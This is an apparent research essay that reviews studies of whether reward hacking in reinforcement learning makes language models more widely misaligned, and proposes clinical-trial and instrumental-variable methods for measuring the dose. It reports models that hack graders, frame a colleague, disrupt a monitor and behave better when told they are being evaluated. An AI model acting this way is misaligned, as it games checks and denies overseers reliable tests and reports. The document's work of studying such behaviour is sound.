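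The permutation test also treats each reinforcement learning run as independent, but all four document-trained runs seem to start from the same document-trained model. The test is therefore good evidence that this model responds differently from the original Llama, but weaker evidence that another round of document training would have the same effect.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their positive tone, strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. In a further experiment, they showed that documents can change what a model learns from hacking. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which hack tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Neither these documents nor hacking alone had much effect on how often Llama gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions, but the two together raised the rate substantially.

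None of this compares different ways of finding a hack, because the document-trained models had the same code in their prompts as the others.

### The UK AI Security Institute's scores

Golechha and colleagues compared hints with implanted knowledge more directly. They took six misalignment tests from Anthropic's 2025 study and dropped two that worked badly on open models. One counted evasive answers about the model's goals as misaligned, and the other required the model to decode a cipher. The four they kept were Monitor Disruption, Frame Colleague, a set of questions about alignment, and the open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge flagged only clearly malicious, deceptive or power-seeking answers.

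The table gives the published scores for individual runs. The runs with hints are the most misaligned ones in that setting, so they aren't a fair sample.

| Model and KL penalty or run | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hints** | | | | | |
| Olmo 7B, β = 0 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% | 4.3% |
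| Olmo 32B, β = 0 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, β = 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| **Documents** | | | | | |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| **Documents and hints** | | | | | |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2% | 44% | 10.1% |
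| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% | 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3% | 16% | 5.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, run 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14% | 0% | 2.3% |

Each overall score equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests still seem to count as zeros. Averaging only the four remaining tests would make every overall score 50% higher.

Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague account for more than half of every overall score, and for about 90% of the 12.8% overall score in the first document-only run. Without them, most runs would show little sign of misalignment. "Misalignment" here therefore mostly means a willingness to frame a colleague or obstruct a monitor in two particular stories.

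Scores also varied between runs with the same settings. The smaller Olmo framed its colleague in 65% of attempts in one document-only run and 39% in the other. If each rate comes from 100 attempts, which seems likely because the percentages are whole numbers, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points. The 26-point gap is too large to be sampling error in the test alone, so the two runs probably produced models that behave differently.

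To separate the effect of hacking from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, the researchers also trained models with the hacks disabled. Compared with these models:

- **With hints,** most models that hacked scored higher on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, but GPT-OSS 120B barely changed.
- **With documents,** the larger Olmo's overall score rose significantly. The evidence for the smaller one was weaker, because training without hacks also made it somewhat more misaligned.
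- **With both,** the two Olmo models and GPT-OSS 20B scored significantly higher, while GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly lower.

GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack in that last setting, so more hacking doesn't always go with a higher misalignment score. The documents also raised the scores of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS 120B before reinforcement learning began, as they did for Jose and Stastny's Llama. Anyone who compared the trained model with the original would wrongly attribute that part of the increase to hacking.

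The smaller Olmo scored 10–13% with documents and about 4% with hints, while the larger Olmo scored about 6% with either. Implanted knowledge might make hacking more harmful, but only the smaller model's scores fit that explanation, and they could also come from a difference in starting points. The runs with hints started from versions of Olmo that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, whereas the runs with documents started from earlier versions.

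These scores are low in absolute terms, but the Olmo models may not be very prone to emergent misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues finetuned the larger model directly on insecure code, the method that produced the original finding, its overall score rose by only about 4 points.

### Hacking with almost no wider misalignment

The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to hack frequently without documents or hints, and then showed almost no wider misalignment. GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 scored near zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. On the open-ended questions, misalignment rates were around 1%. In Petri, the trained and untrained versions of GPT-OSS did not differ significantly.

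The hacking itself did spread, with the trained models cheating more than the untrained ones on ImpossibleBench, in a chess test against the program Stockfish, and on a set of tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up, even when a better one was available. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward or a malicious character.

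They also tried to make the models misaligned. Their harsh prohibition prompt called reward hacking a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model, so that a model that kept hacking might come to see itself that way. After about 50 training steps with this prompt, the model hacked slightly more on ImpossibleBench but otherwise behaved the same.

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several reasons why their results differ from earlier ones.

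#### The choice of models

GPT-OSS and Kimi may be hard to make misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt this because both models became misaligned when finetuned on examples of bad behaviour, and because the Institute found some misalignment in GPT-OSS. However, the Institute found clear increases only in the 20-billion-parameter version. The 120-billion-parameter version, which Yudelson and Ivanov used, showed almost no increase with hints and a decrease with documents and hints. The two studies therefore agree about the larger version, and the choice of model looks like a better explanation than Yudelson and Ivanov allow.

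Finetuning and reinforcement learning could also affect the same model differently. Finetuning usually trains a model on text it didn't write, which can push it towards a new character. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own responses, so a model with a stable character may be harder to change. This idea came up in the discussion below the post, and the experiment doesn't test it.

#### The variety of hacks

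A model that uses the same few hacks everywhere might learn to see itself as a cheat, whereas one that needs many different hacks might learn only a set of techniques. That would explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found less misalignment than the Institute, whose tasks had three hacks. Golechha and colleagues predict the opposite. They think a model can memorise three hacks without changing much else, while a large variety would force it to learn a more general habit of seeking reward.

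Anthropic's results slightly favour Golechha and colleagues' prediction. Anthropic found strong misalignment, and its production tasks were probably at least as varied as Yudelson and Ivanov's. But it used a different model and different training, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks may also have been too similar in subject, since almost all involved software. Their models did hack more on software tasks than on other tasks. But earlier studies produced wider misalignment from programming tasks alone, so a narrow subject can't be the whole explanation.

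#### The lack of documents

Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait linked to other bad behaviour, while a model that discovers hacks without reading such documents might see each one as just another way to pass a test. Jose and Stastny's results support this, because hacking did more harm to the model that had read the documents.

But documents aren't necessary for misalignment, since Anthropic and the Institute both found some misalignment in models that had only hints in the prompt. A prompt that describes "reward hacks" may also lead the model to group them as one kind of behaviour. If so, Yudelson and Ivanov's models are the only ones in these studies that learned without such a label.

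#### Weak or unusual training

Longer or better-tuned training might have produced more misalignment. This is more plausible for Kimi, which was harder to train. GPT-OSS hacked robustly, so too little hacking is a less convincing explanation for its results.

The KL penalty may also matter. With a higher penalty, the Institute's models more often seemed to work on the problem honestly in their reasoning, then hacked anyway. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't reason about the hack may have merely memorised it, and so may change less in other ways. Their own scores are mixed evidence for this, since the smaller Olmo scored almost the same at β = 0 and β = 0.02. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS is a stronger counterexample, because they used no KL penalty and the model often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, yet it didn't become more widely misaligned.

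Their result may also be less unusual than it looks. One commenter on the post says several earlier attempts to produce misalignment by teaching models to hack failed and were never published. The commenter gives no details, but if this is right, hacking leads to misalignment less often than the published studies suggest.

### Changes that the tests can miss

Training can change a model in ways that standard tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard open-ended questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data.

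| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Whether a dose appears to have any effect can therefore depend on the prompt. A researcher who used only the standard questions would see an almost flat dose-response curve and might conclude that insecure code was harmless in these mixtures.

These experiments used supervised finetuning, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models might also behave worse when a question resembles their training tasks. Another commenter asked whether they had checked for this, and none of the misalignment tests they describe does.

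Permissive prompts can hide misalignment in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers. When they later put the same instruction before unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own responses, so it may carry less of this risk, but it probably still carries some. The models that Jose and Stastny permitted to hack may therefore differ more from models that never hacked than their scores show.

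Hacking can also change a model in ways that misalignment tests aren't designed to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model follows what it thinks a grader wants. They finetuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

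grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second.

A model that always sides with the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that ignores both authorities would have a gap near zero.

They applied this measure to two hackers that Redwood Research had trained from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. These hackers are probably Yudelson and Ivanov's models. The hacking training raised GPT-OSS's average gap from 33 points to 86, and raised Kimi's far less. If these are the same models, GPT-OSS became much more responsive to graders while its misalignment scores stayed near zero. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yudelson and Ivanov's view that GPT-OSS lacked a general drive for reward, because the measure used programming tasks similar to those it was trained on.

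A model like this is also harder to test. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that does what it expects graders to reward may behave well in an alignment test for that reason alone. Golechha and colleagues found a possible example in a misaligned Olmo model. Telling it in the prompt that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically, although the effects were small and they tested only two models.

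Models can become more attentive to graders even when they seldom hack. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that successful hacks remained very rare during part of o3's training, so the dose measured by realized hack rate was near zero. Over the same period, the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded and monitored. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found no sign of the malicious character seen in emergent misalignment.

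### Does it matter how the model found the hack?

The three main studies could be read as a trend in which models that receive more help finding hacks become more misaligned.

| Study | Models | Source of the hacks | Kinds of hack | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Code in the prompt, with or without documents | 2 | Clear, and greater with documents |
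| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | 3 | Inconsistent, mostly in two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120b, Kimi K2.5 | The model's own exploration | Many | Almost none |

But the studies also differ in their models, tasks, numbers of hacks and training methods, and partly in their tests. Any of these differences could have produced the same pattern. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train a comparison model with hints on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their study whether finding the hacks without hints made a difference. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that a hack rate determines how misaligned a model becomes, but it doesn't show that the differences in misalignment are due to how easy the hacks were to find.

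The Institute's sweep of hint styles comes closest to testing discoverability, because it varied how much the prompt revealed about the hack while keeping the model and tasks the same. Without a KL penalty, the larger Olmo had an overall misalignment score of 8.6% in a run whose label seems to mean subtle hints, and 4.9% with code in the prompt. The model became more misaligned when it had less help, which is the opposite of the trend between studies. This may be because working out a hack changes a model more than copying one does.

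However, these are single runs, chosen because their scores were among the highest in the sweep. They differ by 3.7 points, while two runs of the smaller Olmo with identical documents and hints differed by 4.7. The run with the same apparently subtle hints and a KL penalty of 0.1 scored only 4.4%, so the penalty may have mattered as much as the hint.

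## Should the realized hack rate replace the nominal setting as the dose?

The realized hack rate better measures how much hacking training reinforced, but it shouldn't replace the nominal setting as the dose. The researcher assigns the setting, whereas the hack rate depends partly on the model, and a model that hacks readily might have misbehaved anyway. Clinical researchers face the same problem because patients in trials often don't take their assigned treatment. Their methods suggest comparing models by setting first, then using the hack rate to work out how much hacking the setting caused.

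### The case for the realized rate

Training can't reinforce a hack that the model never produces. EleutherAI's smaller Qwen 3 models trained on problems full of exploits and disguised hints, but barely learned to hack. Measured by the nominal setting, they still received a dose of reward hacking. If they had passed every misalignment test, that would have shown almost nothing about the effects of hacking.

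Settings also have no common unit. Level 1 in Roth and colleagues' Wordle games led to no hacking in two models but some in the others. One laboratory's "subtle" hint may reveal more than another's "detailed" one. Hack rates are easier to compare if laboratories calculate them the same way, but models with equal hack rates have sometimes behaved quite differently after training.

In drug research, the prescribed dose is like the nominal setting, and the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood is like the realized hack rate. The two can differ because patients may skip pills, and because the same pill can produce different concentrations in different patients. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, count drug traces in bodily fluids among the more objective measures of whether patients took their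 treatment. They trust pill counts and interviews less, since patients can throw pills away or misremember.

But blood concentration can mislead too. Patients with failing kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so they tend to have higher concentrations, and they are also sicker. A plot of deaths against concentration could therefore make a harmless drug look dangerous. This is called confounding, which happens when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

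### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project is the best-known example of the confounding that can arise when patients are compared by how much of their treatment they actually took. It enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of several treatments, including clofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats. In 1980 the project's researchers compared men who had taken at least 80% of their pills with men who had taken fewer. The table gives the share who died within five years, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*.

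| Assigned treatment | Took at least 80% | Took less than 80% | Everyone in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The clofibrate row alone is not good evidence that taking the drug saves lives, because the gap in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't was even larger on the placebo. The placebo is very unlikely to have cut deaths by 13 percentage points, so the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in some way that affected survival. They may have had healthier habits, or the others may have stopped because they were getting sicker. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, but this made little difference.

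A trial of aspirin after heart attacks found the same pattern. Among patients on placebo, 5.1% of those who reliably took their pills died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't.

In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) disagree with the many people who concluded that no adjustment could fix such comparisons. They reanalysed the placebo group and included information collected at visits every four months, such as new symptoms and test results. Their method gives extra weight to men who kept taking the pills despite signs that usually led others to stop. In an earlier version of this analysis, the gap in survival fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. In the main 2018 analysis it fell to almost zero, but with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 13 points.

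This is reasonable evidence that adjustment can work when researchers have detailed records. But the placebo group had 2,787 men, while a study of reward hacking may have ten training runs. A researcher could record each run's solve rate, reasoning about the grader and misalignment at regular checkpoints, but ten runs are far too few to adjust for all three measurements.

#### The same problem in models

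A strong interest in pleasing graders could make a model both hack more and behave differently in misalignment tests. A model could also start to hack more because it became less honest halfway through training for some other reason, and the hack rate would then look like the cause of the drop in honesty that preceded it.

Confounding is likely to be worst when researchers compare different models, because the models also differ in training data, size and earlier reinforcement learning. It should be milder among runs that start from the same model and differ only in random choices, such as which rollouts the model samples. Even then, a chance event early in training could make a run more prone to both hacking and misalignment.

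Researchers could create something like the placebo row by training each model twice, once with the loopholes open and once with them closed. They would then check whether the models that hacked most with the loopholes open were also the most misaligned after training with them closed. No hack earns a reward when the loopholes are closed, so a strong relationship would suggest that readiness to hack and misalignment go together for some reason other than rewarded hacking.

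### Three ways to analyse one experiment

Suppose a researcher trains many copies of a model and randomly assigns each one a weak or a strong hint. Half of the runs are more prone to hacking than the other half, but the researcher can't tell which are which. In this invented example, each 1-point rise in the hack rate causes a 0.10-point rise in misalignment. The runs more prone to hacking are also 2 points more misaligned for reasons unrelated to hacking.

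| Type of run | Hint | Hack rate | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | Weak | 0% | 0% |
| Eager | Weak | 40% | 6% |
| Reluctant | Strong | 40% | 4% |
| Eager | Strong | 100% | 12% |

Runs with the weak hint average a 20% hack rate and 3% misalignment, while runs with the strong hint average a 70% hack rate and 8% misalignment.

#### By assigned setting

The simplest analysis compares all runs with the strong hint to all runs with the weak one, whether or not they hacked. Misalignment differs by 8 − 3 = 5 points. Clinical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. An early example is Joseph Bell's 1941 trial of a whooping cough vaccine, which compared two randomly chosen groups of children even though some in the vaccine group had never received the vaccine.

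Randomisation makes this comparison fair, because a run's tendency to hack doesn't affect which hint it gets. Developers can also use the comparison to learn how mentioning a loophole or leaving a file readable affects the model. They can make those choices, but they can't choose a hack rate directly.

Comparing runs by their nominal setting doesn't show how much harm a given amount of hacking does. If the strong hint had raised the hack rate by only 5 points, misalignment would have risen by only half a point, and the researcher might have concluded that hacking is harmless. Dodd and colleagues warn about the same problem in trials meant to show that two treatments work equally well. When patients switch treatments, the groups become more alike, so the trial is more likely to find no difference. A study that reports no effect of reward hacking should therefore show that its settings produced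 very different hack rates.

#### By realized hack rate

Plotting misalignment against the hack rate, with equal numbers of all four kinds of run, gives a slope of about 0.12 instead of the true 0.10. With only the weak-hint runs, the slope is 6/40 = 0.15, which is 50% larger than the true effect. Part of the difference in misalignment between eager and reluctant runs comes from eagerness itself, so the slope overstates the effect of hacking. The bias is smaller when runs with both hints are included because the researcher's random assignment then accounts for more of the variation in hack rates.

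Clinical researchers call this an as-treated analysis. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial that compared medical honey with ordinary wound dressings. Some staff arranged for their younger, fitter patients to have honey even when the trial had assigned those patients ordinary dressings. Comparing everyone who received honey with everyone who didn't would make honey look better than it was.

Leaving out runs in which the model didn't hack causes a related problem. Jose and Stastny, for example, compare Llama models that learned to hack with and without synthetic documents. If hacking is harder to learn without the documents, the runs where a model learns it anyway may be unusual. The bias is probably modest in their study, since all the runs came from one original model, but the results for every run would be useful alongside the comparison.

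#### The setting as an instrument

The last method uses the randomly assigned setting to estimate the effect of hacking itself. An instrument is something that changes how much treatment people receive and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The simplest estimate is

effect per point of hacking = difference in misalignment / difference in hack rate,

where both differences are between settings. In the invented example, this is

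(8 − 3) / (70 − 20) = 5 / 50 = 0.10,

which is the true effect. Eagerness doesn't distort it because eager runs are equally common in both groups.

Economists have used the same ratio to estimate how much an extra year of school raises pay. Angrist and Imbens, in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (1995), compared American men born in the first and last quarters of the year. Children born early in the year started school at an older age, so they had less schooling when they reached the legal leaving age. In one census, men born in the last quarter had 0.1758 more years of schooling on average, and their weekly wages were about 0.935% higher. The ratio is 0.935/0.1758, or about 5.3% more pay for each extra year of school. Grouping men by birth quarter avoids comparing those who chose to stay in school with those who chose to leave.

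Hinting at an exploit resembles what clinical researchers call an encouragement design, in which they randomly encourage some people to take a treatment, such as an exam preparation course, and let them decide whether to take it. A researcher who gives a model hints likewise encourages hacking but doesn't determine how often the model does it.

The vitamin A trial in Indonesia shows how much the effect of being assigned a treatment can differ from the effect of receiving it. Researchers assigned villages to receive vitamin A supplements or nothing, but the distribution system missed 20% of the children who should have received them. Assigning a village to the programme reduced infant deaths by about 40%. The estimated reduction was more than 70% among children whom the programme could reach.

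Missing a fifth of the children can't alone explain such a large difference. If those children had faced an average risk of death, the reduction among the others would have been about 40/0.8 = 50%. A 70% reduction implies that the missed children faced roughly twice the average risk. A direct comparison of treated and untreated children would have counted this extra risk as a benefit of vitamin A.

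#### When the hint has its own effect

Now suppose that the strong hint also reassures the model that hacking is acceptable, which lowers misalignment by 2 points whatever the hack rate. Average misalignment with the strong hint is then 6% instead of 8%, and the ratio becomes

(6 − 3) / (70 − 20) = 3 / 50 = 0.06.

Hacking is as harmful as before, but the estimate is 40% too low. In general, the bias is

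direct effect of the setting / difference in hack rate,

or −2/50 = −0.04 here.

The bias grows as the difference in hack rates shrinks. If the strong hint raised the hack rate by only 10 points, hacking would add 1 point of misalignment and the reassurance would remove 2. The ratio would be (1 − 2)/10 = −0.10, so hacking would seem to reduce misalignment.

### Does a planted exploit meet the assumptions?

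*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) sets out the requirements for an instrument when people either take a treatment or don't. Angrist and Imbens extended the approach to treatments that come in different amounts, such as years of schooling, and this version fits a hack rate. Planted exploits meet some of the requirements more easily than most instruments in economics do, but one requirement is a serious problem for hints.

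#### Random assignment

A researcher can randomly assign settings to training runs, so this should be the easiest requirement to meet, but a study can still fail it. If all the runs with strong hints come first and someone then fixes a bug in the training code, the earlier and later runs differ in more than the hint. Stopping a run early because it isn't hacking, or publishing only the most misaligned runs, has a similar effect.

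Randomisation also covers only what the researcher assigned, so each model needs runs at every setting.

#### A strong effect on hacking

The setting has to change the hack rate substantially, because the ratio divides by that change. Suppose misalignment differs by 1 point, and the measured difference in hack rates is 10 points with a standard error of 5. The true difference in hack rates could plausibly be 2 points or 18, which would make the ratio 0.50 or 0.06, so we would learn very little about the size of the effect.

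A pilot can show whether a setting is strong enough to produce hacking. Levels 1 to 5 of the Wordle filesystem would be useless for Qwen, which never hacked at any of them. If nearly all rollouts end up hacking at every setting, the final hack rate will barely distinguish the settings, although the cumulative share may still differ.

#### No other route to the outcome

The realized hack rate can replace the nominal setting as the dose only if the setting affects misalignment solely by changing how much the model hacks. Hints often violate this condition, since they can also suggest that hacking is allowed or forbidden. Synthetic documents violate it more clearly, because they can change misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning.

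Changing a file's location or an exploit's complexity should usually be safer, because the researcher can leave the prompt unchanged. These settings can still affect the model in other ways.

| What the researcher varies | How else it could affect misalignment |
|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | Suggests whether hacking is acceptable |
| Synthetic documents | Teach attitudes towards hacking and AI |
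| Difficulty of the honest task | Changes how often honest work fails and what the model learns from it |
| Depth of a file, or number of decoys | Makes the model search through more files |
| Complexity of the exploit | Makes the model reason more about how to cheat |
| Share of tasks with an exploit | Changes how much practice the model gets on tasks without one |

For file placement, the best comparison is probably between levels that differ only in depth or decoys. In the Wordle games, level 0 includes a hint in the prompt, and level 5 uses encryption, which may make the file seem off limits. A model that opens the encrypted file might not learn the same lesson as one that finds an ordinary file.

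Varying an exploit's complexity raises a similar concern, because working out a hack may change a model more than copying one. It is therefore probably riskier than moving a file one folder down, though it is less risky than adding a permissive hint.

Researchers can partly test this requirement by closing the loopholes and training with both settings. Hacking then earns nothing in either group, so any difference in misalignment must come from something other than hacking. In the invented example, runs with the strong hint would be 2 points less misaligned than runs with the weak one. Adding those 2 points to the original difference would give the correct ratio, (3 + 2)/50 = 0.10.

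This correction works only if the other route has the same effect when the loopholes are open, and it may not. Permission to hack could have a much larger effect on a model that is hacking. A difference between closed runs would therefore be good evidence of a problem, but finding no difference would not prove that the instrument is valid.

#### No reversals

A setting meant to encourage hacking must not discourage it in some runs. Angrist and Imbens show how reversals can hide a real effect. Adapting their example, suppose a hint makes two thirds of runs hack but stops the other third from hacking. If hacking raises misalignment by 3 points in the first group and 6 in the second, the average change is

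2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0.

The hint appears to have no effect on misalignment, even though hacking made every run worse.

Prohibitions could realistically cause reversals, since Prasad and colleagues' rule against shortcuts reduced hacking in one model but increased it in another. Adding working code to a plain description could also cause reversals, because the larger Olmo learned to hack more consistently from detailed English than from code. Moving a file deeper seems less likely to increase hacking in any run, although a model might ignore an obvious file as a trap and use one it had to search for.

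Researchers can't test for reversals directly, because they can't observe what a run would have done under the other setting. But if there are no reversals, the share of runs above any given hack rate should be at least as high in the easier setting. If a strong hint produced more runs above 80% than a weak one, but also more below 10%, that would suggest the strong hint lowered the hack rate in some runs, unless chance explains the pattern. Angrist and Imbens made the same check on their census data and found the expected pattern. Passing the check doesn't rule out reversals, because equal numbers of runs could move in opposite directions.

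#### Enough training runs

The precision of the ratio depends on the number of independent training runs. Pairs of identical runs of the smaller Olmo in Golechha and colleagues' study suggest that chance alone gives misalignment scores a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points. If it is 3 points, and each setting has five runs, the difference in average misalignment has a standard error of

3 × √(2/5) = 1.9 points.

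Dividing by the 50-point difference in hack rates gives a standard error of 0.038 for the ratio. The estimate of 0.10 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19, even if the hack rates were known exactly. With 20 runs per setting, the interval would be about 0.06 to 0.14.

The method is also less precise than plotting the outcome against the realized treatment, because it uses only the variation that the setting caused. In Angrist and Imbens's first sample, of 122,223 men, the standard error from the birth-date comparison was about 40 times as large as that from comparing wages with years of schooling. The loss of precision can be much smaller with planted exploits, because birth dates had only a weak effect on schooling, changing it by less than a fifth of a year. But a researcher with two runs per setting would do better to report the raw results than to calculate a ratio.

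### Which models and hack rates the ratio describes

Even a valid ratio estimates only the local average treatment effect, which Imbens and Angrist (1994) defined as the average effect for those whose treatment changes because of the instrument. Here the instrument is the hint, so a run that would hack just as much with either hint doesn't contribute to that average.

This could matter a lot when an experiment combines different models. Golechha and colleagues' document-trained Olmo models learned to hack with or without hints, while the GPT-OSS models learned only with them. Using the hints as an instrument for whether a model learned to hack would therefore mostly measure hacking's effect on GPT-OSS. The larger GPT-OSS model showed little emergent misalignment, so the estimate could be near zero even if hacking had a large effect on Olmo.

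The ratio also depends on which hack rates the settings cover. Angrist and Imbens show that when a treatment comes in different amounts, the ratio is a weighted average of the effects of each extra unit. A unit gets more weight if the instrument moves more people across it. In the schooling example, most of the weight fell on the later years of high school because the law mainly affected students who wanted to leave then. The estimate was higher for men born in the 1930s than for men born in the 1920s (8.9% per year versus 5.3%), perhaps because more of the weight fell on college years, which tend to raise earnings more.

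Suppose hacking does no harm until the hack rate reaches 50%, after which each extra percentage point adds 0.2 points of misalignment. If all the runs at a setting have the same hack rate, comparing different pairs of settings gives very different estimates of hacking's effect.

| Hack rates at the two settings | Rise in misalignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 0 points | 0 |
| 20% and 70% | 4 points | 0.08 |
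| 50% and 90% | 8 points | 0.20 |

Each of the three ratios is correct for the range it covers, but none would reveal the threshold by itself. To find it, a researcher needs several settings spread across the range. Two laboratories that used different ranges could also reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake.

It is better to use the hack rate itself than to count each run as a hacker or a non-hacker, which makes the ratio harder to interpret. Suppose the strong hint raises the share of runs that pass a 50% hack rate from 30% to 70%, and average misalignment rises by 5 points. Dividing 5 by 0.4 gives an estimate that becoming a hacker adds 12.5 points. But the hint may also have increased hacking in runs that stayed below 50% or were already above it. The calculation attributes any misalignment caused by that extra hacking to crossing the threshold, so the estimate will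 tend to be too large.

### Setting the hack rate directly

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning each training run a target hack rate. Pharmacologists sometimes do the equivalent by assigning each patient a target blood concentration and adjusting the dose until the patient reaches it. To reach a target hack rate, researchers can adjust the tasks or control which rollouts the model learns from.

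#### Tuning the tasks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used six toy environments for a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. In one, the model had to repeat a phrase once but earned extra reward for repeating it more often. They adjusted the conditions for hacking in each environment until ordinary training ended in a high rate of hacking. Before training, 0.3% to 14.7% of responses were hacks, depending on the environment.

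They didn't aim for a particular percentage, and a target such as 40% would be much harder to hit. Hacking tends to spread quickly once it takes hold, and its onset varies between identical runs, so pilot runs that happen to average 40% might predict the main experiment poorly.

A simpler method is to plant the exploit in only some of the tasks. If 40% of tasks contain it and the model eventually hacks whenever it can, the overall hack rate will settle near 40%. Ward and colleagues' environments allow hacking on half of the prompts, which caps the overall rate at 50%. But a model that always hacks the 40% of tasks that allow it may learn something different from one that can hack every task and does so 40% of the time. The first might learn to recognise exploitable tasks and behave honestly on the rest.

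Tuning makes hack rates more similar by letting the setting vary, so models with matched rates may have had different information and permission. Calibrated tasks also can't show how often hacking would arise in ordinary training, because the researcher selected them to produce hacking.

#### Fixing the hacked share of each update

A researcher could control the share of hacks in each training update instead of changing the tasks. The model would attempt the tasks as usual, a rule would label the hacks, and the training code would select rollouts so that hacks made up, say, 30% of each batch. The researcher could assign shares of 0%, 30% and 60% to different runs while keeping the prompt and the exploit the same.

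The code could also keep every rollout and adjust the weights. If a share h of the rollouts are hacks and the target share is s, each hack gets a weight of s/h and each other rollout gets (1 − s)/(1 − h). At h = 80% and s = 30%, a hack counts as 0.375 rollouts and any other rollout as 3.5. This becomes impractical when h is close to 0% or 100%. At h = 99% and the same target, each non-hack rollout would count as 70, so the update would depend heavily on a handful of examples.

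Even with the share fixed, the strength with which training reinforces hacking can vary. Suppose that only the hacks earn a reward in a GRPO group of 16 rollouts. With four hacks in the group, each has an advantage of √(12/4) = 1.73, for a total of 6.9. With 12 hacks, each has an advantage of √(4/12) = 0.58, and the total is again 6.9. If the code calculated advantages after selecting the rollouts, tripling the number of hacks would therefore leave their total advantage unchanged. The researcher would have to control and report both the share and the advantages.

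This design gives up some realism because it breaks the link in ordinary training between how often a model hacks and how many hacks it learns from. A run assigned a 30% share might end up hacking in most of its rollouts, so the share of hacks in its updates would no longer match its behaviour. Filtering could also favour unusual hacks or easy problems unless the researcher selected rollouts randomly within each problem. If the rule missed some hacks, they would enter the updates as honest work, even in runs assigned a 0% share.

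Still, fixing the hacked share is probably the best way to test whether reinforcing more hacks causes more misalignment, because it controls the supposed cause most directly. Comparing ordinary settings is better for predicting what a developer would see after leaving a loophole open. A well-funded study could do both, starting with a small model to check whether the filtered runs train normally.

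### What a study should report

The main result should be the outcome at each assigned setting, with every run included, even runs where the model never found the exploit and runs where it learned to hack and then stopped. If a technical failure makes a run unusable, researchers should report the failure and the run's assigned setting.

The rest of the report should let readers see how much hacking each setting caused and calculate other versions of the dose:

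- the hack rate at every training step for each run, the rule for labelling hacks and the checkpoint used for the misalignment tests
- the difference in hack rates between settings, with an interval based on the number of training runs
- misalignment before training, and after training with the loopholes closed at each setting
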